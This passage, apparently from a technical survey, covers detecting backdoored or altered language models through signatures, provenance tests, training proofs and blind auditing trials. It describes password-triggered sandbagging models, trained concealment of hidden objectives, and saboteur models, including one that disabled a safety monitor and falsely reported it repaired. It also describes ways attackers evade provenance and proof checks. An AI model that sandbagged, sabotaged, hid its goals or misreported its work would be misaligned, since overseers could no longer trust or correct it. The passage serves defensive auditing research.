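These results do not contradict each other, because they concern attackers with different powers.

| How the hidden rule enters the model | Who can do this | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | A data supplier, or anyone who trains the model | A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule (Kaneko) |
| Random numbers used in training | Whoever runs the training | In some networks with one hidden layer, even the weights do not reveal the backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) |
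| Direct choice of the weights or of the whole function | Whoever writes the final file | Queries cannot reveal the backdoor in any kind of model (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022), and no efficient defence can recognise triggers in all networks (Christiano and colleagues) |

An auditor needs to ask who could have written the weights. If a company trained a model itself on data it bought, a supplier who controlled only the labels could not have planted a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. Kaneko's theorem does not rule out such a rule if the supplier also tailored the inputs to it. Finding no backdoor is still weak evidence that none exists if the auditor has never seen a triggered prompt. If an untrusted publisher wrote the weights and the auditor can only query the model, no number of ordinary answers can rule out a cryptographic backdoor.

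The theorems prove that a skilled attacker can hide some backdoors in some networks, but inspecting the weights can still reveal many cruder changes. For example, ROME edits the weights directly, and subtracting the original weights from the edited ones reveals the subject of the edited fact.

Suppose 2% of the models from some source have a backdoor, and no audit can find a quarter of those backdoors. An audit finds 80% of the rest and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a backdoor falls from 2% to about 0.8%. An audit that found every detectable backdoor would lower it only to about 0.5%. To lower the chance further, the auditor needs evidence of how the publisher produced the weights, including where the random numbers came from.

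## Signatures that show a model file is unaltered

A digital signature can establish who released a model file and whether anyone has changed it since. Checking the signature doesn't require running the model or examining its weights. Evidence about how the publisher produced the model builds on these two facts. Linux distributions have signed their software packages for decades, but model publishers only began to adopt a common signing format in 2025.

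### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces a 256-bit hash, and the same file always gives the same one. An ordinary checksum, such as the sum of all the weights, would not be safe, because an attacker could raise one weight and lower another by the same amount without changing the sum. Nobody knows how to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

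Suppose an attacker changes one weight from 0.5 to 0.50049, the next value that a common 16-bit format can store. In a model with eight billion weights, this flips one bit out of 128 billion, but about half of the 256 bits in the file's hash will change. Comparing hashes therefore reveals the edit, while questioning the model almost certainly would not. However, the new hash doesn't show the size or purpose of the change, so it can't be used to tell a rounding error from a backdoor.

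The user also needs the correct hash from a source the attacker can't alter. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a stored hash shows a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that it was the right file to begin with. The publisher can vouch for the hash by signing it digitally with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

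RSA, an older signature scheme still in wide use, shows how this works. The publisher picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and makes public their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. Knowing the primes, the publisher can calculate a private exponent, 7. If the file's hash is 5, the signature is the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 33, which is 14. Anyone can check that 14³ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 5. If an edit changes the hash to 6, the signature no longer matches. To sign the new hash, an attacker would need the private exponent, and so the prime factors of 33. Real keys use a product of more than 600 digits, which nobody has factored.

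### Signing a whole model

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a library for signing them together in April 2025, announced by Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. In June 2025, the group set out the format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The process has five steps:

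1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder.

2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.

3. It signs the manifest.

4. The publisher puts the manifest and signature in a separate file beside the model, whose own files stay as they were.

5. After downloading the model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

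After the one-weight edit, the hash of the altered file no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker updates the manifest to match, the signature no longer matches. The attacker could sign the new manifest with another key, but that signature would carry the wrong identity. The software can detect this only if the user tells it whose signature to expect. A user who mistakes a look-alike account for the real publisher and enters that account's identity would see verification succeed on a tampered model.

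The manifest also protects the other files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this by signing a small IBM model and then deleting only its settings file, after which verification fails. Separate signatures for each file would be weaker, because an attacker could combine files that the publisher had signed for different versions.

### Keys and identities

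A publisher who signs with a long-lived private key must keep it secret for as long as people rely on it. Sigstore, a set of free signing services, avoids this by using an identity the publisher already has, such as a GitHub account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. The publisher, or an automated training job, proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The certificate and signature then go into a public log. A user can check that the certificate names the expected identity and that the log contains the entry, even after the certificate expires.

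The log also allows a company to spot signatures made in its name without its approval, provided that someone at the company watches it.

Neither method protects users if an attacker controls the publisher's own systems. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. The first malicious releases came from the project's own automated release process and carried valid attestations, which are signed statements about a file's origin. A later batch, uploaded with a leaked access token, had none. This difference helped investigators tell the two batches apart, but checking attestations would not have warned users about the first batch. Google (2025) likewise assumes that the training infrastructure is not compromised when it says that signing lets users trust a model.

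### Which platforms sign models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. Each signed model has a badge, and users can download NVIDIA's public certificate to check the signature.

Progress at Google's Kaggle is less clear. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the platforms with OMS built in, but then describes an experimental prototype in which Kaggle would sign each model during upload, using the uploader's identity.

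Hugging Face matters most because it hosts more than two million models, but it does not appear to have adopted OMS by late 2026. It offers an older, optional kind of signature. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, uploaders can sign each commit (a recorded set of changes) with their own key, and the site marks it "Verified" if the signature checks out. Unsigned commits have no signing status. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Changelog* announced that automated systems could publish models without a stored access token. This removes a token that attackers could steal, but the announcement doesn't mention a signature that downloaders could check. Publishers can still add an OMS file to their own repositories.

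Even where signatures exist, users often don't check them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that systems which download models and run them for users still rely on manual steps to check signatures, although Red Hat ships a tool that automates this. Ordinary software has a similar problem. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested 25 popular programs for installing software against simulated malicious repositories, and only two verified everything they downloaded.

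### What a new signature has to record

Fine-tuning a model or converting it to another format changes the files, so the original signature no longer applies. The person who made the change can sign the result, but the new signature only identifies that person. A news summariser with hidden political edits could have a valid signature from its publisher.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has proposed signing more information about each change. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out three levels of maturity.

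| Level | What the publisher signs | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | The hashes of the model's files | Who released the model, and that it has not changed since |
| 2. Signature chaining | Also links to the models it came from | Which signed original the publisher says it used |
| 3. Structured attestations | Also statements about training, data and test results | Whether those statements meet the user's own rules |

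At the second level, the signed record of a fine-tuned model could contain the hash of its base model. A checker who wants to subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's could then use the hash to identify the exact base model, and that model's own signature to confirm that their copy is genuine. When CoSAI published its paper in September 2025, the OMS library did not yet support signed records of how a model was made.

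A publisher can also sign a false statement. CoSAI says users should trust a publisher less after catching a lie, but this only helps if someone detects the lie. Cryptographic proofs about the training run are an attempt to avoid relying on the publisher's word.

CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious platform altering a model only for users who check the signature, so CoSAI overstates the protection when it claims that signing eliminates this risk completely. CoSAI itself recommends checking the signature after download and again just before loading the model.

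### Converted copies

People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often about four. The signature on the original doesn't cover this copy, which often comes from a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of quantised copies in the GGUF format. Of the 198 that contained a suitable file, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion and get an identical file, although the original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them.

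Often, only a little information was missing. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files made from four Qwen models. Using only what the publisher had disclosed, they reproduced one. After Liu and Tsai added two details, the number format used for each matrix and a compiler setting, seven matched on an ordinary PC processor.

That setting controls whether the processor rounds a product before adding another number to it. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.2 × 1.2 − 1.4. If it rounds the product first, it gets 1.4 − 1.4 = 0, but if it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.04. Such differences caused the conversion software to use different scaling factors and therefore store different weights. Two unaltered conversions can therefore have different hashes, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. Rounding the product first removed the differences between the two types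 of processor in Liu and Tsai's main test. The loss in quality was negligible, with perplexity at 10.750 instead of 10.744.

A checker could accept small differences instead, but an attacker could hide changes among them. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could make the smallest possible change to each of up to about 0.2% of the weights, spread evenly, and the changes could pass as legitimate variation. A targeted edit to the vectors that represent tokens also escaped their statistical test. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact reproduction, with a signed record of all the inputs. This would expose a dishonest converter, but not a publisher who had tampered with the original, because an honest conversion would carry the tampering over.

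### Records of a model's ancestry

Most models have no signed link to their parent model, only a description. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used such descriptions to build family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The trees help find models that may share a flaw, but they depend on what uploaders chose to declare. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that gaps in this information can hide a model's true history.

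An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as its datasets and licences. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined bills generated from public repositories. All the required fields were present, but details specific to AI, such as the model's limitations, were often thin or missing. A bill can therefore pass a completeness check and still contain little to help someone investigate an edit.

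### Testing for undeclared ancestry

If a publisher doesn't name the base model, or names the wrong one, a checker can look for similarities that unrelated models would not share. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test, from outputs alone, whether two models are more alike than unrelated models are. Across more than 600 models with up to four billion weights, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 5% to 10% of the models it flagged were not derived.

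With both sets of weights, a checker can use the method that Thakur and Khoury (2026) propose in *Training Leaves Traces*:

1. In each layer, multiply the MLP's output matrix by its input matrix to get a square matrix M.

2. Remove the part that even unrelated trained models have in common, which is a multiple of the identity matrix I. This leaves R = M − (t/d)I, where t is the sum of M's diagonal entries and d is its number of rows.

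3. Measure how similar R is in the two models, and average the results over all layers. Identical models score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

For example, if M has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 1), then t/d is 2 and R has the rows (1, 1) and (0, −1).

Someone who has copied a model can disguise the copy by reordering the units inside each MLP, which moves the weights to different places without changing the model's answers. When Thakur and Khoury did this to four public models, a direct comparison of the weights lost more than 93% of its signal. Their own score did not change, because it uses the product, where the reordering cancels out.

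They also compared Llama 2 7B with ten other public models. Its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. The seven unrelated models scored no more than 0.0004. The formal guarantee is weak, however. The method calls two models related if their score exceeds that of every unrelated model tested, so using seven unrelated models only guarantees that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight.

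The two models must have the same number of layers and the same vector length, and the score can't show which came first. An attacker may also be able to lower the score. In a test on small networks, reducing it to the threshold lowered performance by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below the threshold lowered performance by 12%.

A high score identifies the original to use for a closer comparison, but it does not show that the copy is harmless. If someone used ROME to write one false fact into Llama 2 7B, the edited model would still score close to 1, because 31 of its 32 layers would be identical to the original's.

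## Proving that a change came from the declared procedure

The simplest way to check a publisher's signed account of a change is to repeat the change and compare the results. This is practical for a ROME edit to an open model, because anyone with the base model, the code and the new fact can redo the edit quickly. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because it takes far more computing and may use data the publisher can't share, such as medical records or licensed text.

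Cryptographic proofs can avoid both problems. The publisher trains the model and produces a short proof that the training followed the declared procedure. A checker can verify the proof without seeing the data or repeating the training. Cryptographers call such a proof zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about its private inputs.

### What the publisher proves

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a system for LoRA that covers the whole path from base model to released model. The publisher makes three things public: a hash of the base model's weights, a description of the training program, and a commitment to the data. A commitment is a short fingerprint that stops the publisher from changing the data later. The program's description includes the measure of error, the rule for updating weights and the number of steps. The publisher then proves,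 in four steps, that this program and this data turned the base model into the released one:

1. Commit to the data. The publisher hashes every training example together with its source and licence, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. Changing one comma in one example would change this final hash. With 200,000 examples, the publisher can show that a particular example belongs to the set by giving 18 intermediate hashes.

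2. Choose the batches. Each training step uses a small batch of examples. A public starting number, called a seed, determines which examples go into each batch, so the checker can recompute the choice. If the choice has to stay secret, the publisher proves only that every example came from the committed set. The publisher can also prove that the batches stayed within a limit, such as at most 5% medical examples.

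3. Prove each update. The publisher proves that it ran the model on the batch, calculated how each trainable weight affected the error (the gradient), and changed the weights by the declared rule. Under the simplest rule, a weight of 0.50, a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1 give a new weight of 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48. A publisher who wrote 0.60 instead could not produce a valid proof. Each proof also contains hashes of the weights before and after the step.

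4. Fold the proofs together. A new proof shows that the proofs for two neighbouring steps are valid, and that the later step starts from the weights with which the earlier one ended. Repeating this in pairs reduces 1,000 proofs to one in ten rounds.

In tests by Akgül and colleagues, the final proof was 4.1 megabytes and a laptop verified it in 0.18 seconds. When they deliberately changed the learning rate or another training setting, the proof failed.

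The seed determines the order of the training examples, which affects what a model learns. A publisher who picks the seed could therefore try thousands and keep the one that gives the result it wants. It is safer if someone else picks the seed after the publisher has committed to the data.

### Checking a long sum without adding it up

Most of the computation in a training step is matrix multiplication, and every entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a checker verify such a sum without adding its terms. The prover first commits to the terms, written as the values a polynomial takes when each of its variables is 0 or 1. In each round, the checker replaces one variable with a random number, which halves the number of terms left, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. After the last round, one value of the polynomial remains, which the checker compares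 with the commitment.

Suppose the terms are 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the prover claims they add up to 11. The polynomial f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + xy gives these four terms when x and y are each 0 or 1.

- The prover adds up the terms over y and sends the result, 3 + 5x. At x = 0 and x = 1 this gives 3 and 8, which add up to 11 as claimed. The checker picks x = 4, where the value is 23.
- The prover sends f(4, y), which is 9 + 5y. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 9 and 14, which add up to 23. The checker picks y = 2, where the value is 19.
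- The commitment confirms that f(4, 2) is 19.

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false line at the start, such as 4 + 4x. This line meets the true one only at x = 1, so any other choice of x leaves the prover with a false value to defend in the next round. In real systems, the random numbers come from a range of about 10⁷⁶ values, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing the check.

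Some functions in a language model, such as the one that turns logits into probabilities, involve more than adding and multiplying. For these, the prover and checker agree on a table of allowed pairs, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

### Three systems compared

Systems with similar descriptions can certify quite different things. The system in *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, proves that the calculations in each LoRA step were done correctly. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) aims to prove which dataset a model was trained on without the heavy computation needed to prove the training itself.

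| What the checker learns | Akgül and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Namazi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data belongs to a declared dataset | Yes | No | No, only that an authority signed a description of a dataset |
| The publisher chose the batches as declared | Yes, with a public seed | No | No |
| Each update follows from the batch | Yes | Yes | No |
| One proof covers the whole run | Yes | No, each step has its own | No proof of the run |

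Namazi and colleagues present ZKPROV as proof that a model learned from an authorised dataset. An organisation such as a hospital signs a description of its data. The model's publisher commits to ΔW, the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, and multiplies ΔW by a vector v derived from secret numbers tied to that description. The publisher then proves that the signature is valid, that ΔW is the difference between the two models, and that the multiplication is correct.

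None of this requires ΔW to come from the hospital's data. If ΔW is (0, 3) and v is (2, 5), the publisher commits to their product, 15. A publisher who trained on other data and got a ΔW of (1, 1) would commit to 7, and the proof would still be valid. ZKPROV also ties each proof to a question and an answer, but does not prove that the model produced the answer. It shows that the publisher holds a signed description of a dataset, which is much weaker evidence than its summary suggests.

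Its proving time is also unclear. Namazi and colleagues report 0.8 to 1.5 seconds in two tests but 122 seconds in a comparison with other systems. The times in the two tests match to a hundredth of a millisecond, even though one test varied the number of layers and the other the number of datasets.

### What the proofs cost

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collected the published performance figures in November 2026. With VeriLoRA, proving one LoRA step took 122 to 249 seconds on one graphics card for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours, while the training alone would take about two to four minutes.

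A realistic run would take longer. The published times are for steps with a single training example, and they exclude another 156 to 554 seconds for commitments. If the publisher had to redo every commitment at each step, 1,000 steps would take 77 to 223 hours. The publisher can reuse some commitments, though, because they cover base weights that never change.

If proving time rises in proportion to batch size, using 64 examples per step would increase it from 34 to 69 hours to three to six months. Since training doesn't have to wait for the proofs, a publisher with 100 graphics cards could prove different parts of the run at the same time and finish in one to two days.

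Verifying a proof takes less time than producing one, but measurements vary. Liao and colleagues report verification times of 1.9 to 3.7 seconds per step, while Xia and colleagues measured 12 to 47 seconds with the same software. Xia and colleagues also found that proving a step for a model with seven billion weights took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running the step without a proof. At the reported verification speeds, checking 1,000 separate proofs would take between half an hour and 13 hours. Folding them into one, as Akgül and colleagues do, would avoid most of this work for the checker.

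Akgül and colleagues report proving times of 17 or 31 seconds per step, depending on the size of the LoRA correction. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, so proving it would take 15 to 27 hours. They don't name the base model, so we can't tell how much of the difference from VeriLoRA comes from a better method and how much from a smaller model.

Proofs are slow partly because they use whole numbers of up to 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one LoRA step on a model with seven billion weights, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. It fits this on one card only by handling the layers one at a time. Full fine-tuning is harder to prove because every weight changes. Another system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for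 VGG-11, an image classifier much smaller than today's language models.

### Proving a score instead of the training

A publisher can avoid these burdens by proving a property of the finished model instead. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The auditor first decides what to measure and what result would be acceptable. The auditor reveals the test inputs only after the publisher has committed to the weights. The publisher then runs the model on them and proves the score.

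This order stops the publisher from training the model on the test. It also stops the publisher from submitting a clean model for the audit and releasing a different one, if users can check the released model against the same commitment. The auditor can measure how well the model predicts ordinary text, how it responds to harmful requests, or whether it does worse on texts about one group of people than another.

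Proving the main operations for one 512-token input took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verifying the proof took less than half a second. These times exclude some parts of a complete proof, but they don't grow with the length of the training. At 131 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 test inputs would take about 36 hours.

The method is useful mainly when the weights are secret, because with an open model the auditor can run the test directly. As with any test, a backdoored model can still pass if the auditor's inputs don't contain the trigger.

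### Cheaper evidence and the trust it needs

Other kinds of evidence about training require much less computation than a proof of every update, but the checker has to trust more people or equipment.

| Evidence | What the checker has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every update | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software | 1,000 to 11,000 times the plain step |
| Secure hardware | The chip's maker and the design of its protected area | 11% to 36% more training time in one system |
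| Repeated runs | At least one of the parties that ran the training | A full run for each party |
| Replay of saved checkpoints | That the publisher did not forge the checkpoints | Storage, and rerunning some of the steps |
| Training Witnesses | A checking program on the publisher's computer | Up to 19% more training time |

Secure hardware is a protected area of a processor that runs a program out of the owner's reach and signs a statement of which program it ran. If someone breaks into the protected area or extracts its signing key, its statements can no longer be trusted. Xia and colleagues describe a system that reduces the work by rerunning only randomly chosen parts of the fine-tuning in secure hardware. To do this, it has to store between 179 and 304 gigabytes of data for every 2,048 training examples with a model of 14 billion weights.

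Several parties can run the same training and compare their results. If two disagree, a referee can find the first step at which their weights differ and rerun only that step. Finding it in a run of 1,000 steps takes about ten comparisons. One honest party is enough to expose a false result, but all the computers must round numbers in exactly the same way, or honest runs will also disagree.

In proof-of-learning, the publisher saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training, and the checker reruns the training between some of them. Different hardware gives slightly different results, so the checker must accept small mismatches. A forger can exploit this by constructing checkpoints that lead to weights obtained another way, with each mismatch small enough to pass. Akgül and colleagues also note that a publisher may be able to manipulate the log or choose which checkpoints to show.

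*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that makes such a log harder to forge. It records every update in a signed chain and reruns a random sample of them. To save time, at each step it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the result instead of all the weights. In a simple case, the weights (2, 5) multiplied by (0.6, 0.8) give 5.2. Changing only one weight changes the result, so a cheat would have to change both, for example to (2.8, 4.4). In general, changing only a few weights alters the recorded hash.

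Random replay is good at catching cheating that involves many updates but poor at catching a direct weight edit, which requires falsifying only one. If the system reruns each update with 5% probability, a publisher who falsifies 100 updates has a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, while one who falsifies a single update has a 95% chance.

If someone edited the model after the last recorded update, the final weights would no longer match the log. Liu and Sharma prove that the chance of such weights passing has an upper limit that depends on the protocol's settings.

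The fast version of the system also assumes that the publisher cannot alter or imitate a scrambled checking program, even though the program runs on a computer the publisher controls. A skilled attacker might well be able to do either, so the system is better suited to researchers comparing results than to auditors checking a hostile publisher.

### Edits that a full proof would expose

Suppose a publisher fine-tunes a news summariser, obtains a proof covering every update, and then uses ROME to add a false claim about a politician. The proof ends with a hash of the weights before the edit, which the published file doesn't match. The publisher can't extend the proof to cover the edit, because the declared training rule would not produce that change. Making the edit between two training steps would also break the proof, since each step has to start from the weights the previous step produced.

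The checker doesn't have to find the edit or know how the publisher made it. The proof would expose a backdoor that the publisher wrote directly into the weights after training, even if querying the model could never reveal it. It would also expose skipped steps and the use of training examples from outside the committed dataset.

### Harmful changes that still pass

The same publisher could put the false claim into the training data instead. If 200 of the 200,000 committed examples repeat it, the model can learn it through correctly calculated updates, and the proof will still be valid. The system Akgül and colleagues describe checks each example's source and licence and applies quotas, but it can't detect false claims or backdoor triggers.

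Someone therefore still has to inspect the data. The commitment makes inspection more useful, because an inspector with access to the examples can hash them and confirm that they are the ones the publisher trained on. A random sample of 3,000 examples would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 200 bad ones, but recognising it may be harder. Minder and colleagues examined a model that had learned to prefer cats by training on lists of numbers, and nobody reading those lists would have expected that preference.

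The proof narrows down how a backdoor could have entered, which helps because Kaneko's theorem limits what an attacker can hide through labels alone. But the checker also has to read the training program. Khilar's attack, which added a penalty that hid the trigger from a search of the weights, would pass if the publisher declared the penalty as part of the program. The checker has to examine the base model too, because the proof can be correct even if training started from a model that already had a backdoor.

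Rounding may leave another gap, because the proof uses approximations and the system therefore accepts small errors in each update. A dishonest publisher could shift a weight by the full permitted error in the same direction at every step. If the permitted error were 0.00001, this could move the weight by 0.01 over 1,000 steps. Whether such shifts could add a useful backdoor would depend on the size of the permitted error and how many weights the publisher could move.

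A proof, like a signature, doesn't cover converted copies of the model. Customers of a web service can't hash the model, so they need a proof that the declared model produced each answer. These proofs have become much faster. Xia and colleagues list a 2024 system that took just under 15 minutes to process a 2,048-token prompt with a model of 13 billion weights. In 2026, the company Attestable reported 53 tokens per second with a model of 31 billion weights. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, no training system has a reported proof for a model with more than 13 billion weights.

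## Trials in which auditors examined secretly altered models

Even with a complete proof of training, someone has to judge what the model learned, often without knowing what to look for. Most tests of detection methods are easier than this because the researchers planted the change themselves. Blind trials are closer to a real audit. One team alters a model, and a second team has a limited time to find out what the first one did.

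### A hidden motive

Marks and colleagues reported one such trial in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips, broke coding conventions and had dozens of other odd habits. All of these habits were attempts to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, and training had taught the model to conceal this aim. The Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models is an open copy of this model.

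Teams had to identify the motive to win, and three of the four did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The search was slow even for specialists, and Kocher and colleagues note that not every team succeeded within tens of researcher-hours.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start fresh each time, so Anthropic gave them the same task. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the motive in 13% of attempts, and tended to stick to its first idea. When another agent pooled the findings of many such investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

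Much of this success depended on access to the training data. The interpretability tools had helped auditors trace the odd habits to the documents that caused them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors who could not see those documents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

A new tool, the natural language autoencoder, raised this figure to between 12% and 15%. It uses one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so an auditor has to confirm them in other ways.

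### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A publisher could train a model to do this so that it appears too weak to be dangerous. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a trial at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to say which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

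Both sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar imitated it on many tasks unless the prompt began with a password of reserved tokens. Oak did so only in hacking exercises, and only if the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks to mislead the auditors.

The blue team had the weights and a trusted copy of Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. It first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes for deception. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely it thought each model was to be sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a harmless one.

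| Model | What the red team had done | Before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging in hacking exercises, overuse of double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuse of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, occasional switches of language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

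The blue team judged one of the five models correctly before it could train them and two afterwards. The first result shows how misleading the evidence was, but it doesn't show that the methods were worse than guessing, because coin tosses would get at most one right about 19% of the time. The team recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy, and it distrusted Yew, which was the trusted reference model with padding.

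Reading transcripts did not expose Cedar because it made the same kinds of mistakes as a real small model. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability raised some harmless models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. The deception probes pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training worked better than the previous approach. The blue team trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task and measured how much its score rose. It had time to do this with every model except Yew, and the training exposed Cedar's sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues later found that the method would have raised Oak's score in the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, but the team had run out of time to try it there. The method can also raise suspicion of harmless models such as Baobab, which gained 10 points on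 science questions, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it was there.

The blue team did better in an earlier practice game, in which it had 40 hours and simpler models. It caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. Neither game gives a reliable detection rate, because the two together involved only ten models and one blue team.

### Saboteurs that did not hide

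Auditors did much better against models that did not try to hide what they were doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested a short version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions.

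An automated agent called Petri held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, based on roughly 700 instructions. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to read the results. He classified all five models correctly and was over 97% confident about each saboteur. In one conversation, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model disabled the monitor's search for signs of misbehaviour and reported that the problem was fixed.

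On their own, Petri's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage, but its summary of thousands of conversations left this evidence out. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

The result provides little evidence about models that conceal sabotage or recognise when they are being tested. Claude often seems to recognise tests. Descriptions from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders showed signs of this on 26% of problems in a standard coding test, but in less than 1% of real conversations. A model that recognises tests could therefore behave well in an audit and differently in use.

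### Automated auditors, tool by tool

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models.

Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to disclose the behaviour. They trained half of each group only on examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the rest with KTO, a method that also penalises answers that disclose the behaviour.

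The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most set-ups, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. Each score in the table is an average over 16 attempts on every model.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
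| Writing as the user, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the suspect model continues plain text outside the chat format. In another method, it writes the user's next message, which may resemble the conversations it was trained on. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the suspect model's answer. The helper model produces many different inputs for these methods and returns all the results.

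Tools that use the model's activations did worse than the best questioning tools. On models trained on documents without KTO, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. These results only weakly support giving auditors the weights, but none of AuditBench's 13 set-ups let the agent compare the suspect model with the original Llama, which is the use of weights that has worked best elsewhere.

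### Why a useful tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues had first checked, on 12 of the models, whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that passed this check still failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

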